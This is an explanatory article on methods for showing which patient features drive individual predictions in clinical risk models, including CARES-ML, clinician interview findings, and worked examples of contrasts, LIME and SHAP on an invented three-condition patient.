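# Explaining which patient features drive individual predictions in clinical machine-learning models

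## Clinical risk models and why clinicians ask what drove a prediction

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of a later event, such as death, sepsis or a complication of surgery. Most older models are point scores that a doctor or nurse can add up by hand. Machine-learning models instead use the records of many earlier patients to learn how facts relate to outcomes, and they can take in hundreds of facts at once. This makes it hard to see why one patient's predicted risk is 2% and another's is 12%. Researchers have therefore developed methods that divide a patient's predicted risk among the facts that went into it, and some hospitals now show clinicians the factors behind a score.

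### From record to risk score

Singapore General Hospital runs a model called CARES-ML (Combined Assessment of Risk Encountered in Surgery, Machine Learning). Before an operation, it estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days and risk of spending more than 24 hours in intensive care. *Utilizing Machine Learning Methods for Preoperative Prediction of Postsurgical Mortality* (Chiew, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the research version.

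Each input to a model is called a feature. Chiew and colleagues took their features from the routine check before anaesthesia: age, sex and weight; recorded comorbidities (conditions besides the one under treatment), such as heart failure or diabetes treated with insulin; the latest blood tests from the 90 days before surgery; and the type and urgency of the operation. They also turned the free-text description of the operation into 265 yes-or-no features, one for each common word.

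The outcome label is the answer the model learns to predict, here whether each past patient died. The time horizon is 30 days, so a patient who died on day 31 counts as a survivor. Labels involve choices, such as the 24-hour threshold for the intensive-care label, which the team set because patients who left sooner could perhaps have recovered safely in a less intensive unit. That label also depends on staff decisions and bed availability as well as how ill the patient was.

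The data covered 90,785 adults who had surgery between January 2012 and October 2016, excluding heart, brain, transplant and burns surgery. Of these, 539 (0.6%) died within 30 days and 1,264 (1.4%) had the long intensive-care stay. The team trained its models on a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, performed best.

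Someone must then choose the alert threshold, the predicted risk above which a system warns the staff or moves the patient to a higher category. The Singapore hospital uses four risk bands, according to *AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks* (Goh, 2023). The surgeon and anaesthetist see the patient about ten days before the operation. Low-risk patients usually go ahead with surgery. For the other three bands, the staff look for risk factors they can improve, and in the higher bands they may consider keyhole surgery or a postponement. The hospital trained the live model, which is newer than the 2020 model, on data from nearly 100,000 patients from 2015 to 2022, according to The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps SGH predict risk of complications after surgery* (2023).

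### How good the score is, and on what scale

The usual measure of a risk model is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so a model can rank them well and still have a useless threshold. For death, the gradient-boosting model of Chiew and colleagues reached 0.96, and the hospital's older nine-variable CARES score reached 0.94. At the threshold used in the test, CARES flagged none of the patients who died. Gradient boosting flagged half of them, and about one in five of the patients it flagged died.

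Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. Of 100 patients given a 5% risk, about five should have the outcome. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, point out that clinicians cannot set sensible thresholds for action if the predicted risks are consistently too high or too low. This can easily happen when an outcome is rare. To give their models enough deaths to learn from, Chiew and colleagues split the survivors into ten groups and combined each group with all the deaths. Each training set then had roughly 6% deaths, compared with 0.6% in the hospital. Without correction, a model trained this way would predict risks that are far too high.

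Many models do their adding up in log-odds, the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. For a risk *p*, logistic regression, the method behind the older CARES score, has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … ,

where each *x* is a feature and each *b* a weight learned from the data. One step on this scale can mean very different things at the bedside. Adding 1 to the log-odds takes a patient from 0.6% to about 1.6%, but takes another from 50% to 73%. In a regression each feature has its own term, which anyone can look up. Boosted trees have no such list, because a single tree can mix several features, and so the contribution of one feature (the part of the predicted risk that belongs to it) has to come from a further calculation.

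A population-level explanation ranks features by their importance across all patients. Chiew and colleagues found that age, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and platelet count ranked near the top for predicting death after surgery. A patient-level explanation accounts for one person's score, and it can differ sharply from the population ranking. In a 30-year-old with failing kidneys, age probably lowers the predicted risk, even though it ranks high overall. *Enabling personalized perioperative risk prediction by using a machine-learning model* gives both kinds of explanation for a model that predicts in-hospital death after surgery, built on 66,846 patients and 201 features. Across the population, the most informative feature was an order for red blood cells placed before the operation. For individual patients, the paper uses waterfall diagrams, which show each feature raising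 or lowering that patient's predicted risk.

### Why clinicians ask

The evidence on what clinicians want comes mostly from small interview studies. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from general practice to surgery, and showed them explanations of a toy example. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care, who saw a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. Both groups were largely discussing tools they had not worked with, since the Dutch clinicians saw very little AI decision support in their own work and none of the Australians had used an AI-driven version of such a warning.

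The clinicians in Australia most often brought up comparison with their own reasoning. Twelve of the 14 said that agreement with their own picture of the patient affected their trust, and seven wanted explanations that fitted the way they already thought. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one explanation to another because "it fits with my ground truth". Four also thought a plausible explanation that might challenge their view would be useful because it would make them think again. These counts are of people who raised a point at least once, so the others may well have agreed. Agreement is weak evidence that a score is right, because doctor and model can share a mistake. Röber and colleagues also warn that a simple explanation that matches the user's expectations may feed confirmation bias.

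Another reason to ask is to catch a wrong or missing entry. The interviews support this only indirectly. Seven of the 14 people interviewed in Rahman said explanations could relieve overload and prompt safety checks, and nine wanted more information beyond vital signs, such as history and comorbidities. Such a check could matter in the Singapore data, where insulin-treated diabetes status was missing for 30% of patients. Chiew and colleagues filled every gap with the median value, which was "no" because only about 3% of patients had the condition on record. Any patient whose insulin-treated diabetes had not been entered was therefore treated as not having it. A clinician can't notice this error from the final risk alone, but can correct it if "insulin-treated diabetes: no" is shown among the inputs.

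The interviews give much clearer evidence that clinicians would use explanations to decide what to examine next. Twelve of the 14 Australians said an explanation would prompt them to review the patient and would be one consideration among many. Ten asked for information they could act on, such as the trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. A senior nurse saw little value in length of stay as an explanation, because everyone on the ward knows that long stays bring complications. Three wanted the system to also name a likely cause, such as sepsis. In the Dutch group, four of the nine who discussed uses for AI mentioned predicting complications, and one wanted to know in advance "what can go wrong and how can we prevent that".

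Developers put more emphasis than the interviewed clinicians did on informing patients as a reason for explaining predictions. Chiew and colleagues present risk prediction as an aid to counselling before surgery, so that patient and doctor can decide together. The Dutch clinicians mentioned patients mainly when discussing how AI tools might affect their relationship with them. Two of eight feared that the tools would distance them from their patients, whose wishes and beliefs are not in the data. Four others were unworried because the clinician would still make the decision in consultation with the patient. None of this establishes that patients want a list of feature contributions, or that clinicians would read one out to them.

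Finally, clinicians have good reason to want grounds they can put into words, because they must answer for their decisions. One of the Dutch interviewees distinguished this responsibility from trust, asking how a doctor who trusts a device can "feel okay with that responsibility when it's not your own thought". Doctors at the hospital in Singapore may change the predicted risk level only within limits, but Hairil Rizal, a senior consultant anaesthetist there, told The Straits Times that they remain responsible for what happens to the patient.

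### What clinicians ask for instead

*Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm* (Linh Thai, 2026) reports other complaints about CARES-ML, drawn from 27 interviews held between February and August 2025 with nurses and clinicians who had used the model at the hospital's Pre-Admission Centre. They thought it was promising for ambiguous cases but added little value in routine ones. The risk outputs seemed generic to them and added little to their own judgement, and they were unsure what they were supposed to do with a given result. Using the tool had become a matter of procedure. They also complained of a fragmented interface, uneven training and uncertainty over whose job it was to act.

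Two of their complaints concern trust. They said that the inputs were opaque and that there was little evidence the model improved outcomes. Patient-level explanations could help with the first complaint, but The Straits Times had reported in 2023 that the tool already flagged factors that raise a patient's risk, such as body mass index and the type of anaesthesia. Either these users did not get that information in a form they could use, or a list of factors was not what they meant by knowing the inputs. Explanations cannot show that the model improves outcomes. To test that, the hospital group, SingHealth, registered a randomised trial with a planned 9,200 patients, *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care (IMAGINATIVE)*. It compares care guided by CARES with care without its calculations, so it can show whether the tool as a whole helps,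 but not how much explaining the score contributes.

Dutch hospital clinicians also wanted to know more about the model itself. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know which patients were included in the training data and which were left out, so that they could judge whether their own patient belonged to that population. They found the AUROC hard to use. One said that a value of 0.88 does not make a model good if the balance between missed cases and false alarms is wrong for the question at hand, as happened with the older CARES score. They also wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment on.

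*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026), a second analysis of the same 16 interviews, draws a sharper contrast between the two groups. The clinicians were concerned mainly with how to use an output and act on it in their daily work, while the AI experts were concerned more with technical characteristics and performance figures. Trust and accountability depended largely on institutions. But the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors, and explaining an individual score cannot provide that support.

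Even the Australians, who were interviewed about explanations, often put the tool's performance first. Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, nine wanted evidence that the tool worked, and 11 said their trust would grow with repeated use and good results. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, then find out what was wrong with the patient. They may have tolerated poor explanations partly because Rahman used only test cases in which the model had been right.

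Clinicians looking at a prototype talked about how its reasoning compared with theirs, while those with a live tool wanted to know what to do next. This contrast is suggestive, but the evidence is too weak to show that explanations appeal only to people who have never used a model. The interviewers asked different questions, all the groups were small, and the Dutch and Australian participants came partly through personal contacts. Whether explanations are needed at all remains in dispute.

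### Three meanings of "why this score?"

Some of the disappointment may arise because the question of what drove a prediction can mean three things. Suppose a woman awaiting bowel surgery has a haemoglobin of 9 grams per decilitre, well below normal, and a high predicted risk of death.

**What did the model use?** This question is about the model's calculation. The answer might be that her haemoglobin accounts for much of the difference between her predicted risk and a typical patient's. That answer can be correct even if the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, because the model used the haemoglobin value it received.

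Haemoglobin's contribution to the prediction gives a doctor a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the patient. She may be losing blood from a tumour, her kidneys may be failing, or the blood test may be wrong. The diagnosis has to come from examination and further tests.

The Singapore hospital treats anaemia when it finds it early enough before surgery, as Goh describes. Estimating how much this lowers a given patient's risk of dying, if at all, requires knowing the effect of treatment. In the data of Chiew and colleagues, the median haemoglobin was 11 among patients who died and 13 among the rest, but some of that gap may reflect the diseases that cause anaemia, which raising haemoglobin would not cure.

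Clinicians distinguish between changing a prediction and helping a patient. When Röber and colleagues showed their interviewees how a changed feature would change a prediction, the discussion turned to whether the same change would help a real patient. A change that lowers the predicted risk can harm the patient. In the 66,846-patient model, the most informative feature was an order for red blood cells, presumably because doctors order blood for patients who are anaemic or likely to bleed. Cancelling the order would probably lower the predicted risk, but it might leave the patient without blood when she needed it.

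## Calculating each feature's contribution for one patient

Suppose a patient over 75 has diabetes and kidney disease, and a model that uses only these three facts puts her risk of dying after surgery at 40%. For a patient with none of the three, the model gives 5%. There are several ways to divide the extra 35 percentage points among the three conditions. This invented case is small enough to work through by hand, because three yes-or-no features allow only eight combinations:

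| Conditions present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Diabetes (D) | 8% |
| Kidney disease (K) | 12% |
| Age over 75 (A) | 10% |
| D and K | 25% |
| D and A | 15% |
| K and A | 20% |
| D, K and A | 40% |

The effect of diabetes depends on whether the patient also has kidney disease. Diabetes alone raises the predicted risk by 3 points, from 5% to 8%, but in a patient with kidney disease it raises the risk by 13 points, from 12% to 25%. Statisticians call this an interaction, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from how they handle it.

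### Reading the terms of an additive model

The method that needs the least computation works only for models with a suitable form, such as logistic regression, where a feature's contribution is its term in the log-odds. A logistic regression that matches the first four rows of the table starts at −2.94 and adds 0.50 for diabetes, 0.95 for kidney disease and 0.75 for age over 75. For this patient the total is −0.74, a risk of 32%. The sum includes everything in the model, and anyone can check it.

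But the model in the table gives 40%, so this regression misses part of the effect of having all three conditions. It could include that part only if someone had added an interaction term before fitting it.

A generalized additive model (GAM) is more flexible because it replaces each straight line with a curve learned from the data:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … .

To explain one patient's prediction, a reader looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the heights. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to 14,199 patients with pneumonia. Its age curve runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about +0.35 for those aged 85 and over. The final model had 46 terms for single features and ten for pairs of features, and readers can view each pair term as a small heat map.

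Reading the terms takes almost no computation once the model is trained, but they can mislead, even though they describe the model exactly, if a sum of curves and a few pairwise terms doesn't fit the outcome well. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model began to put weight on features that did not affect the outcome. A GAM should be less prone to this error because it can fit the curve.

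### Switching a feature and recording the contrast

The second method, which works on any model, is to change one feature in the patient's record, run the model again and measure how much the predicted risk changes. This difference is called a contrast. Removing diabetes from the hypothetical patient's record lowers the predicted risk from 40% to 20%, a contrast of 20 percentage points. The contrast is 25 points for kidney disease and 15 points for age.

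Banerjee, Lio and colleagues (2021), in *A class-contrastive human-interpretable machine learning approach to predict mortality*, used this method on the records of patients with schizophrenia. A neural network compressed the features into ten numbers, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted death from those numbers, with an AUROC of 0.80. For each patient in the test set, the team changed a feature such as delirium to 1 and then to 0, without retraining the model, and recorded the change in predicted probability. The result is easy to put into words, for example "this patient is at high risk because of Alzheimer's dementia and cardiovascular disease, and without both the predicted risk would be much lower."

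That sentence is based on switching two features together, which can give a very different result from switching them one at a time. For the invented patient, removing diabetes and kidney disease together lowers the predicted risk by 30 points, from 40% to 10%. Adding their separate contrasts would give a drop of 45 points.

Single contrasts need only one or two runs of the model per feature, but testing pairs soon takes many more, since 100 features make 4,950 pairs. The method also assumes that "off" has a clear meaning, as it does for a recorded diagnosis but not for creatinine or age in years. Banerjee and colleagues left age out of their contrasts for this reason, and they expect the approach to work less well with continuous features or with hundreds of features. The altered record should also resemble a possible patient. If someone switches off diabetes but leaves insulin among the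 medicines, the model has to make a prediction for a kind of patient that was probably absent from its training data.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that, even in a plain logistic regression, the contrast in predicted probability between two values of a feature differs from patient to patient, because the same change in log-odds can produce different changes in probability.

### Fitting a simple model around the patient

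LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) borrows the readability of an additive model for a model that has no readable terms. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a record made of yes-or-no features, it has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the patient's record, each with a random set of features switched off.
2. Run the complex model on every copy.
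3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the real patient.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, usually with a limit on how many features it may use.

The linear model's coefficients are the features' contributions. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

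The contributions depend on how the copies are weighted in the third step. If each condition switched off halves a copy's weight and the fit includes all eight combinations, the invented patient's contributions are 13.2 points for diabetes, 17.9 for kidney disease and 10.6 for age. If every copy has equal weight instead, they shrink to 10.3, 14.8 and 8.8. If nearly all the weight goes to copies with a single change, they approach the contrasts of 20, 25 and 15. Nothing about the patient determines which weighting is right. If the explanation is limited to two features, it leaves out age.

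LIME also assumes that a straight line describes the model well enough near the patient. With the halving weights, the line gives this patient a risk of 37%, while the model gives 40%. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the patient. They suggest measuring how closely the line matches the model on the copies and showing the result to the user.

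The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in less than three seconds on a laptop. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that enters when LIME fits its linear model.

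### Averaging over every order: SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payoff among the players who had earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied his rule to predictions by treating the features as the players. They built on several earlier methods that had done something similar.

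The calculation starts from the patient with none of the three conditions, at 5%. It adds the real patient's conditions one at a time and credits each with the rise it produces. The trouble is that the credit depends on the order. Diabetes earns 3 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes last. SHAP therefore goes through every order and takes the average:

| Order of adding | Predicted risk at each step | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Age over 75 |
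|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, K, A | 5, 8, 25, 40 | 3 | 17 | 15 |
| D, A, K | 5, 8, 15, 40 | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| K, D, A | 5, 12, 25, 40 | 13 | 7 | 15 |
| K, A, D | 5, 12, 20, 40 | 20 | 7 | 8 |
| A, D, K | 5, 10, 15, 40 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| A, K, D | 5, 10, 20, 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | | **10.7** | **15.2** | **9.2** |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For feature *i* out of a set *N* of *M* features, the SHAP value is

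φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the features in *S* have the patient's values and the others are absent. The second bracket is the rise that feature *i* causes when it joins *S*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

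For diabetes, *S* can be empty, kidney disease alone, age alone, or both. The shares are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

φ(D) = 3/3 + 13/6 + 5/6 + 20/3 = 10.7.

Every row of the table starts at 5 and ends at 40, so the three rises in each row total 35, and so do their averages (35.1 after rounding). A patient's SHAP values always sum to the difference between the patient's prediction and the starting prediction. This property, known as additivity and called local accuracy by Lundberg and Lee, makes a waterfall diagram possible. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows one for a real patient, using a random forest that predicts coronary artery disease. The patient's predicted risk was about 19 points below the average. The type of chest pain lowered it by 15 points, the ST slope, a measurement from an exercise test, raised it by 14, and smaller contributions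 made up the rest.

Shapley also proved that his rule is the only one with these four properties. The contributions sum to the total. Two features that always have the same effect get equal credit. A feature that never changes the prediction gets no credit. If a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs. This uniqueness is a good reason to use SHAP to divide up a gap, but a clinician may have a different question, and later theorems limit what users can infer from the values.

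SHAP also requires an assumption about what it means for a feature to be "absent". A patient can lack a diagnosis but not a creatinine level, so software usually represents an absent feature by averaging over other patients. Choosing different patients can change every contribution. The simplest version of SHAP also treats features as independent. Under that assumption, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. For a logistic regression explained in log-odds, SHAP therefore shows what the reader could already see in the model's terms.

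### Why 35 and 60 are both correct

The three contrasts for the invented patient sum to 60 points, which is more than her entire predicted risk. Both calculations are correct. The sum is larger because the conditions produce some of the risk jointly.

On their own, diabetes, kidney disease and age add 3, 7 and 5 percentage points to the 5% predicted for a patient with none of them. Diabetes and kidney disease together add 10 points beyond their separate effects (25 − 5 − 3 − 7 = 10). Diabetes and age together add an extra 2 points, kidney disease and age an extra 3, and having all three adds another 5. These seven amounts total 35 points.

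Switching off diabetes removes every part that involves it, for a total of 3 + 10 + 2 + 5 = 20. The same happens for the other two conditions, so adding the three contrasts counts each pair's part twice and the three-way part three times. SHAP instead splits each joint part equally among the conditions that produce it, which gives diabetes 3 + 5 + 1 + 1.7 = 10.7.

| Calculation | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Age over 75 | Sum |
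|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one condition to a patient with none | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| SHAP value | 10.7 | 15.2 | 9.2 | 35 |
| LIME, weight halved per condition off | 13.2 | 17.9 | 10.6 | 41.7 |
| Remove one condition from this patient | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60 |

The contrast for diabetes is how much lower the prediction would be if her record did not list diabetes. The SHAP value is a fair share for diabetes of the gap between her prediction and that of a patient with none of the three. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a similar point with an even smaller model that multiplies two features. When both features are 1 and both are 0 in the comparison case, each gets half the credit. When the first feature is already 1 in the comparison case, the second gets all of it. Both ways of dividing the credit are valid for the comparison used.

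If a doctor discovers that the diabetes entry is a mistake, the contrast gives the corrected prediction, 20%. Subtracting the SHAP value from 40% would give about 29%, which the model doesn't predict for any combination of these conditions. But contrasts mislead readers who take them for shares of the risk. A display that listed 20, 25 and 15 points under a 40% risk would look broken because the points add up to 60, and staff would have reason to distrust it.

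All four sets of numbers also omit information, since three contributions cannot reproduce eight predictions. For example, the SHAP values don't show that diabetes and kidney disease are especially dangerous together in this model. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values list the effects of pairs separately, but they make the explanation much longer.

### What SHAP costs and why trees make it fast

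An exact SHAP calculation requires a prediction for every combination of features. Three features make eight combinations, and 20 make more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, but clinical models often have hundreds.

For an arbitrary model, the usual approach is to estimate SHAP values from a sample of feature combinations. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, works much like LIME but uses weights derived from Shapley's formula. It also forces the linear model to match the prediction exactly for both the patient and the starting point. If the fit includes every combination, the coefficients are exactly the SHAP values. In practice it includes only a sample, so the estimates are somewhat noisy.

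Decision trees allow a shortcut that still gives exact contributions. A tree sends each patient through a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf that holds a prediction, and only the features on that path matter for that leaf. Running the tree separately for each combination of features would repeat much of the same work. The TreeSHAP algorithm instead moves down the tree, tracking the proportion of all combinations, grouped by size, that would go into each branch. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains that, because a boosted model is a sum of trees, Shapley's fourth property lets the software calculate contributions for each tree and add them.

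The computation time is proportional to *T* × *L* × *D*², for *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and a depth of *D*. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, this product is about 2.3 million, however many features the model has. For a chronic kidney disease data set with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and more than three years for the interaction values.

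*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaces part of the SHAP calculation with a sum over eight fixed points and runs between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on ordinary processors. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, has adopted the code. Speed is therefore no longer much of a reason to prefer LIME for tree models, although Padmanabhan and colleagues still recommend LIME for large data sets where SHAP would be too slow.

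Path-dependent SHAP, the fastest version, needs no separate set of reference patients. When a feature is absent, it follows both branches of a split on that feature and weights them by how many training patients went each way. However, Wettenstein and colleagues note that it can give different explanations for two trees with identical predictions. Background SHAP avoids this problem by using an explicit set of reference patients, but it takes more computation. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), part of the work in the standard software grows with the number of patients explained multiplied by the number of reference patients. With newer algorithms, that part grows roughly with the sum of the two numbers.

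### Explaining a complex model or using a transparent one

Developers need LIME or SHAP only when people can't understand the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build an understandable model in the first place when decisions have serious consequences. An explanation that captured a complex model perfectly would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Developers would also have to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation.

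This objection applies most directly to LIME, which replaces the model with an approximation. It is weaker against contrasts and exact SHAP values, which come from the model's own predictions. But these summaries also leave information out, and a clinician who sees only the summary can't check what is missing.

Rudin also argues that the loss of accuracy developers expect from a simple model often doesn't occur. When the data consist of well-defined features, as patient records mostly do, simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well once the data are carefully prepared. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should deploy a black box for such decisions without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate.

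Several clinical comparisons support this. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, the GAM had an AUROC of 0.854, or 0.858 with pairs of features included, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026) followed 3.5 million people in Sweden. Its neural network used 35 features and had an AUROC of 0.87 at two years. Cox regression, an additive model for the time until an event, did about as well.

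In other studies, complex models still predict better than simpler ones. Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees beat linear models on all three of their medical data sets, though they did not test a GAM. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) proposes simple point scores but reports that XGBoost tends to predict better on average. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a more flexible additive model on benchmark data. On classification tasks, it closed a median of only 31% of the performance gap between a GAM and XGBoost. This evidence gives a hospital good reason to try a GAM or a well-built regression first, and to accept a complex model if its predictions are better by enough to change decisions.

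The pneumonia project had already found in the 1990s that accuracy isn't the only consideration. Its most accurate model was a neural network. A less accurate system of readable rules, trained on the same kind of data, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a model that used it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, which they could have corrected. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what similar patterns it might contain.

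The later GAM learned the asthma pattern too, but Caruana and colleagues could see it as one curve among 56 terms and could delete or redraw it. They could also see that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for a similar reason. A transparent model can be as wrong as a complex one, but a reviewer can inspect all of it before it is used on patients. SHAP values for one patient at a time would reveal the asthma problem only if someone happened to look at a patient with asthma and questioned why asthma lowered the predicted risk.

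Even a transparent model can have too many terms for a person to take in. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) used data from 50,356 patients to convert five models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant into nomograms, charts that assign points to each value of a feature. Their method extracts the effect of each feature and each pair of features from the original model, then uses the real outcomes to select and weight these effects. All five nomograms kept more than 90% of the original model's above-chance ability to rank patients, but the one derived from a neural network had 30 terms, ten of them for pairs of features. When the team cut the nomograms to between 5 and 11 terms and refitted them, only two of the five stayed above 90%.

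In the same study, GAMs trained from scratch did as well as the complex models. The complex models had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.646, compared with 0.645 for a plain GAM and 0.647 for a GAM built from boosted trees. This is limited support for simple models, because no model predicted these deaths well and there was little to gain from a complex one.

### Using SHAP to design a transparent model

SHAP can also help build a readable model that is then used without it. Yan and Tsaftaris did this in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data* (November 2026), using the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland. Of these, 8,489 (3.85%) had a fall or related injury within a year.

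They first trained a random survival forest, a version of the random forest that predicts the time until an event, and calculated SHAP values for it. They then used these values to redesign a Cox model with 59 candidate features. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, an earlier version of the work by Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), sets out the rules for the redesign. A feature whose contributions are close to zero is a candidate for removal. If a feature's contributions don't rise or fall steadily with its value, it probably needs a nonlinear term. If they differ between younger and older patients, for example, the model probably needs an interaction between that feature and age.

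The published analysis removed 15 features. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and the deprivation of the patient's area, and interactions of age with stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and loop diuretics (a type of water tablet). Yan and Tsaftaris compared the resulting model with the original Cox model using the C-index, which extends the AUROC to data on when events happen and has the same scale. The C-index is the proportion of pairs of patients in which the model assigned the higher risk to the one who fell first. It excludes pairs whose order is unknown, for example because one patient moved away before the other fell.

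The redesigned model scored 0.719 with 70 parameters, and the original scored 0.715 with 73. This means the redesigned model put about four more pairs in every thousand in the right order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.001 to 0.007, so the improvement is probably real, but it is too small for a clinician to notice. Calibration was practically unchanged. The original model seems to have had no nonlinear terms or interactions, and a statistician might have gained as much by adding a few sensible ones without SHAP.

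The method was more useful when the team started from all 409 features. The SHAP results led them to drop 304, and the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722 while the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, improved from 0.846 to 0.952. But the recommendations depend on the details of the study. The earlier version, which used a somewhat different group of patients, produced 221 suggested interactions, compared with four in the published version. In both versions, the team tested the models only on people from the same region as the training data.

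## Choosing the reference patient, the scale and the grouping of features

The SHAP values for the invented patient with diabetes, kidney disease and age over 75 depend partly on the analyst's choices. The analyst chose a reference patient with none of the three conditions, measured contributions in percentage points and treated each condition as a separate feature. Other choices would give different contributions for the same model and patient, with the predicted risk still at 40%.

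### The reference patient

Suppose the reference patient already has diabetes, so the calculation starts at 8% and only kidney disease and age remain to be added. If kidney disease is added first, the predicted risk goes from 8% to 25% to 40%, which gives 17 points to kidney disease and 15 to age. If age is added first, the risk goes from 8% to 15% to 40%, which gives 7 points to age and 25 to kidney disease. Averaged over the two orders, kidney disease contributes 21 points, age 11 and diabetes 0.

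| Reference | Starting risk | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Age over 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 5% | 10.7 | 15.2 | 9.2 |
| Diabetes only | 8% | 0 | 21 | 11 |
| Age over 75 only | 10% | 12.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Two patients: one with none, one with diabetes only | 6.5% | 5.3 | 18.1 | 10.1 |

The 0 for diabetes means only that the patient and the reference both have diabetes. Her diabetes still affects the prediction, and it is the reason kidney disease now contributes 21 points instead of 15.2.

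This is consistent with Shapley's proof that his rule is the only fair one, because the proof assumes a fixed payoff for every combination of players, and there are several ways to calculate those payoffs from a model. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes this argument and warns that the choice among them can change the contributions qualitatively as well as in size.

The last row of the table shows the result of using a group of reference patients. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show that each feature's contribution is then the average of its contributions calculated against each member separately. They advise against replacing the group with one average record if the model is non-linear. An average record may also describe an impossible patient, such as one who is 20% diabetic. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*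 (2026) points out that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the result. Zero is a particularly bad default for clinical data because some features, such as weight, can never be zero in a living patient.

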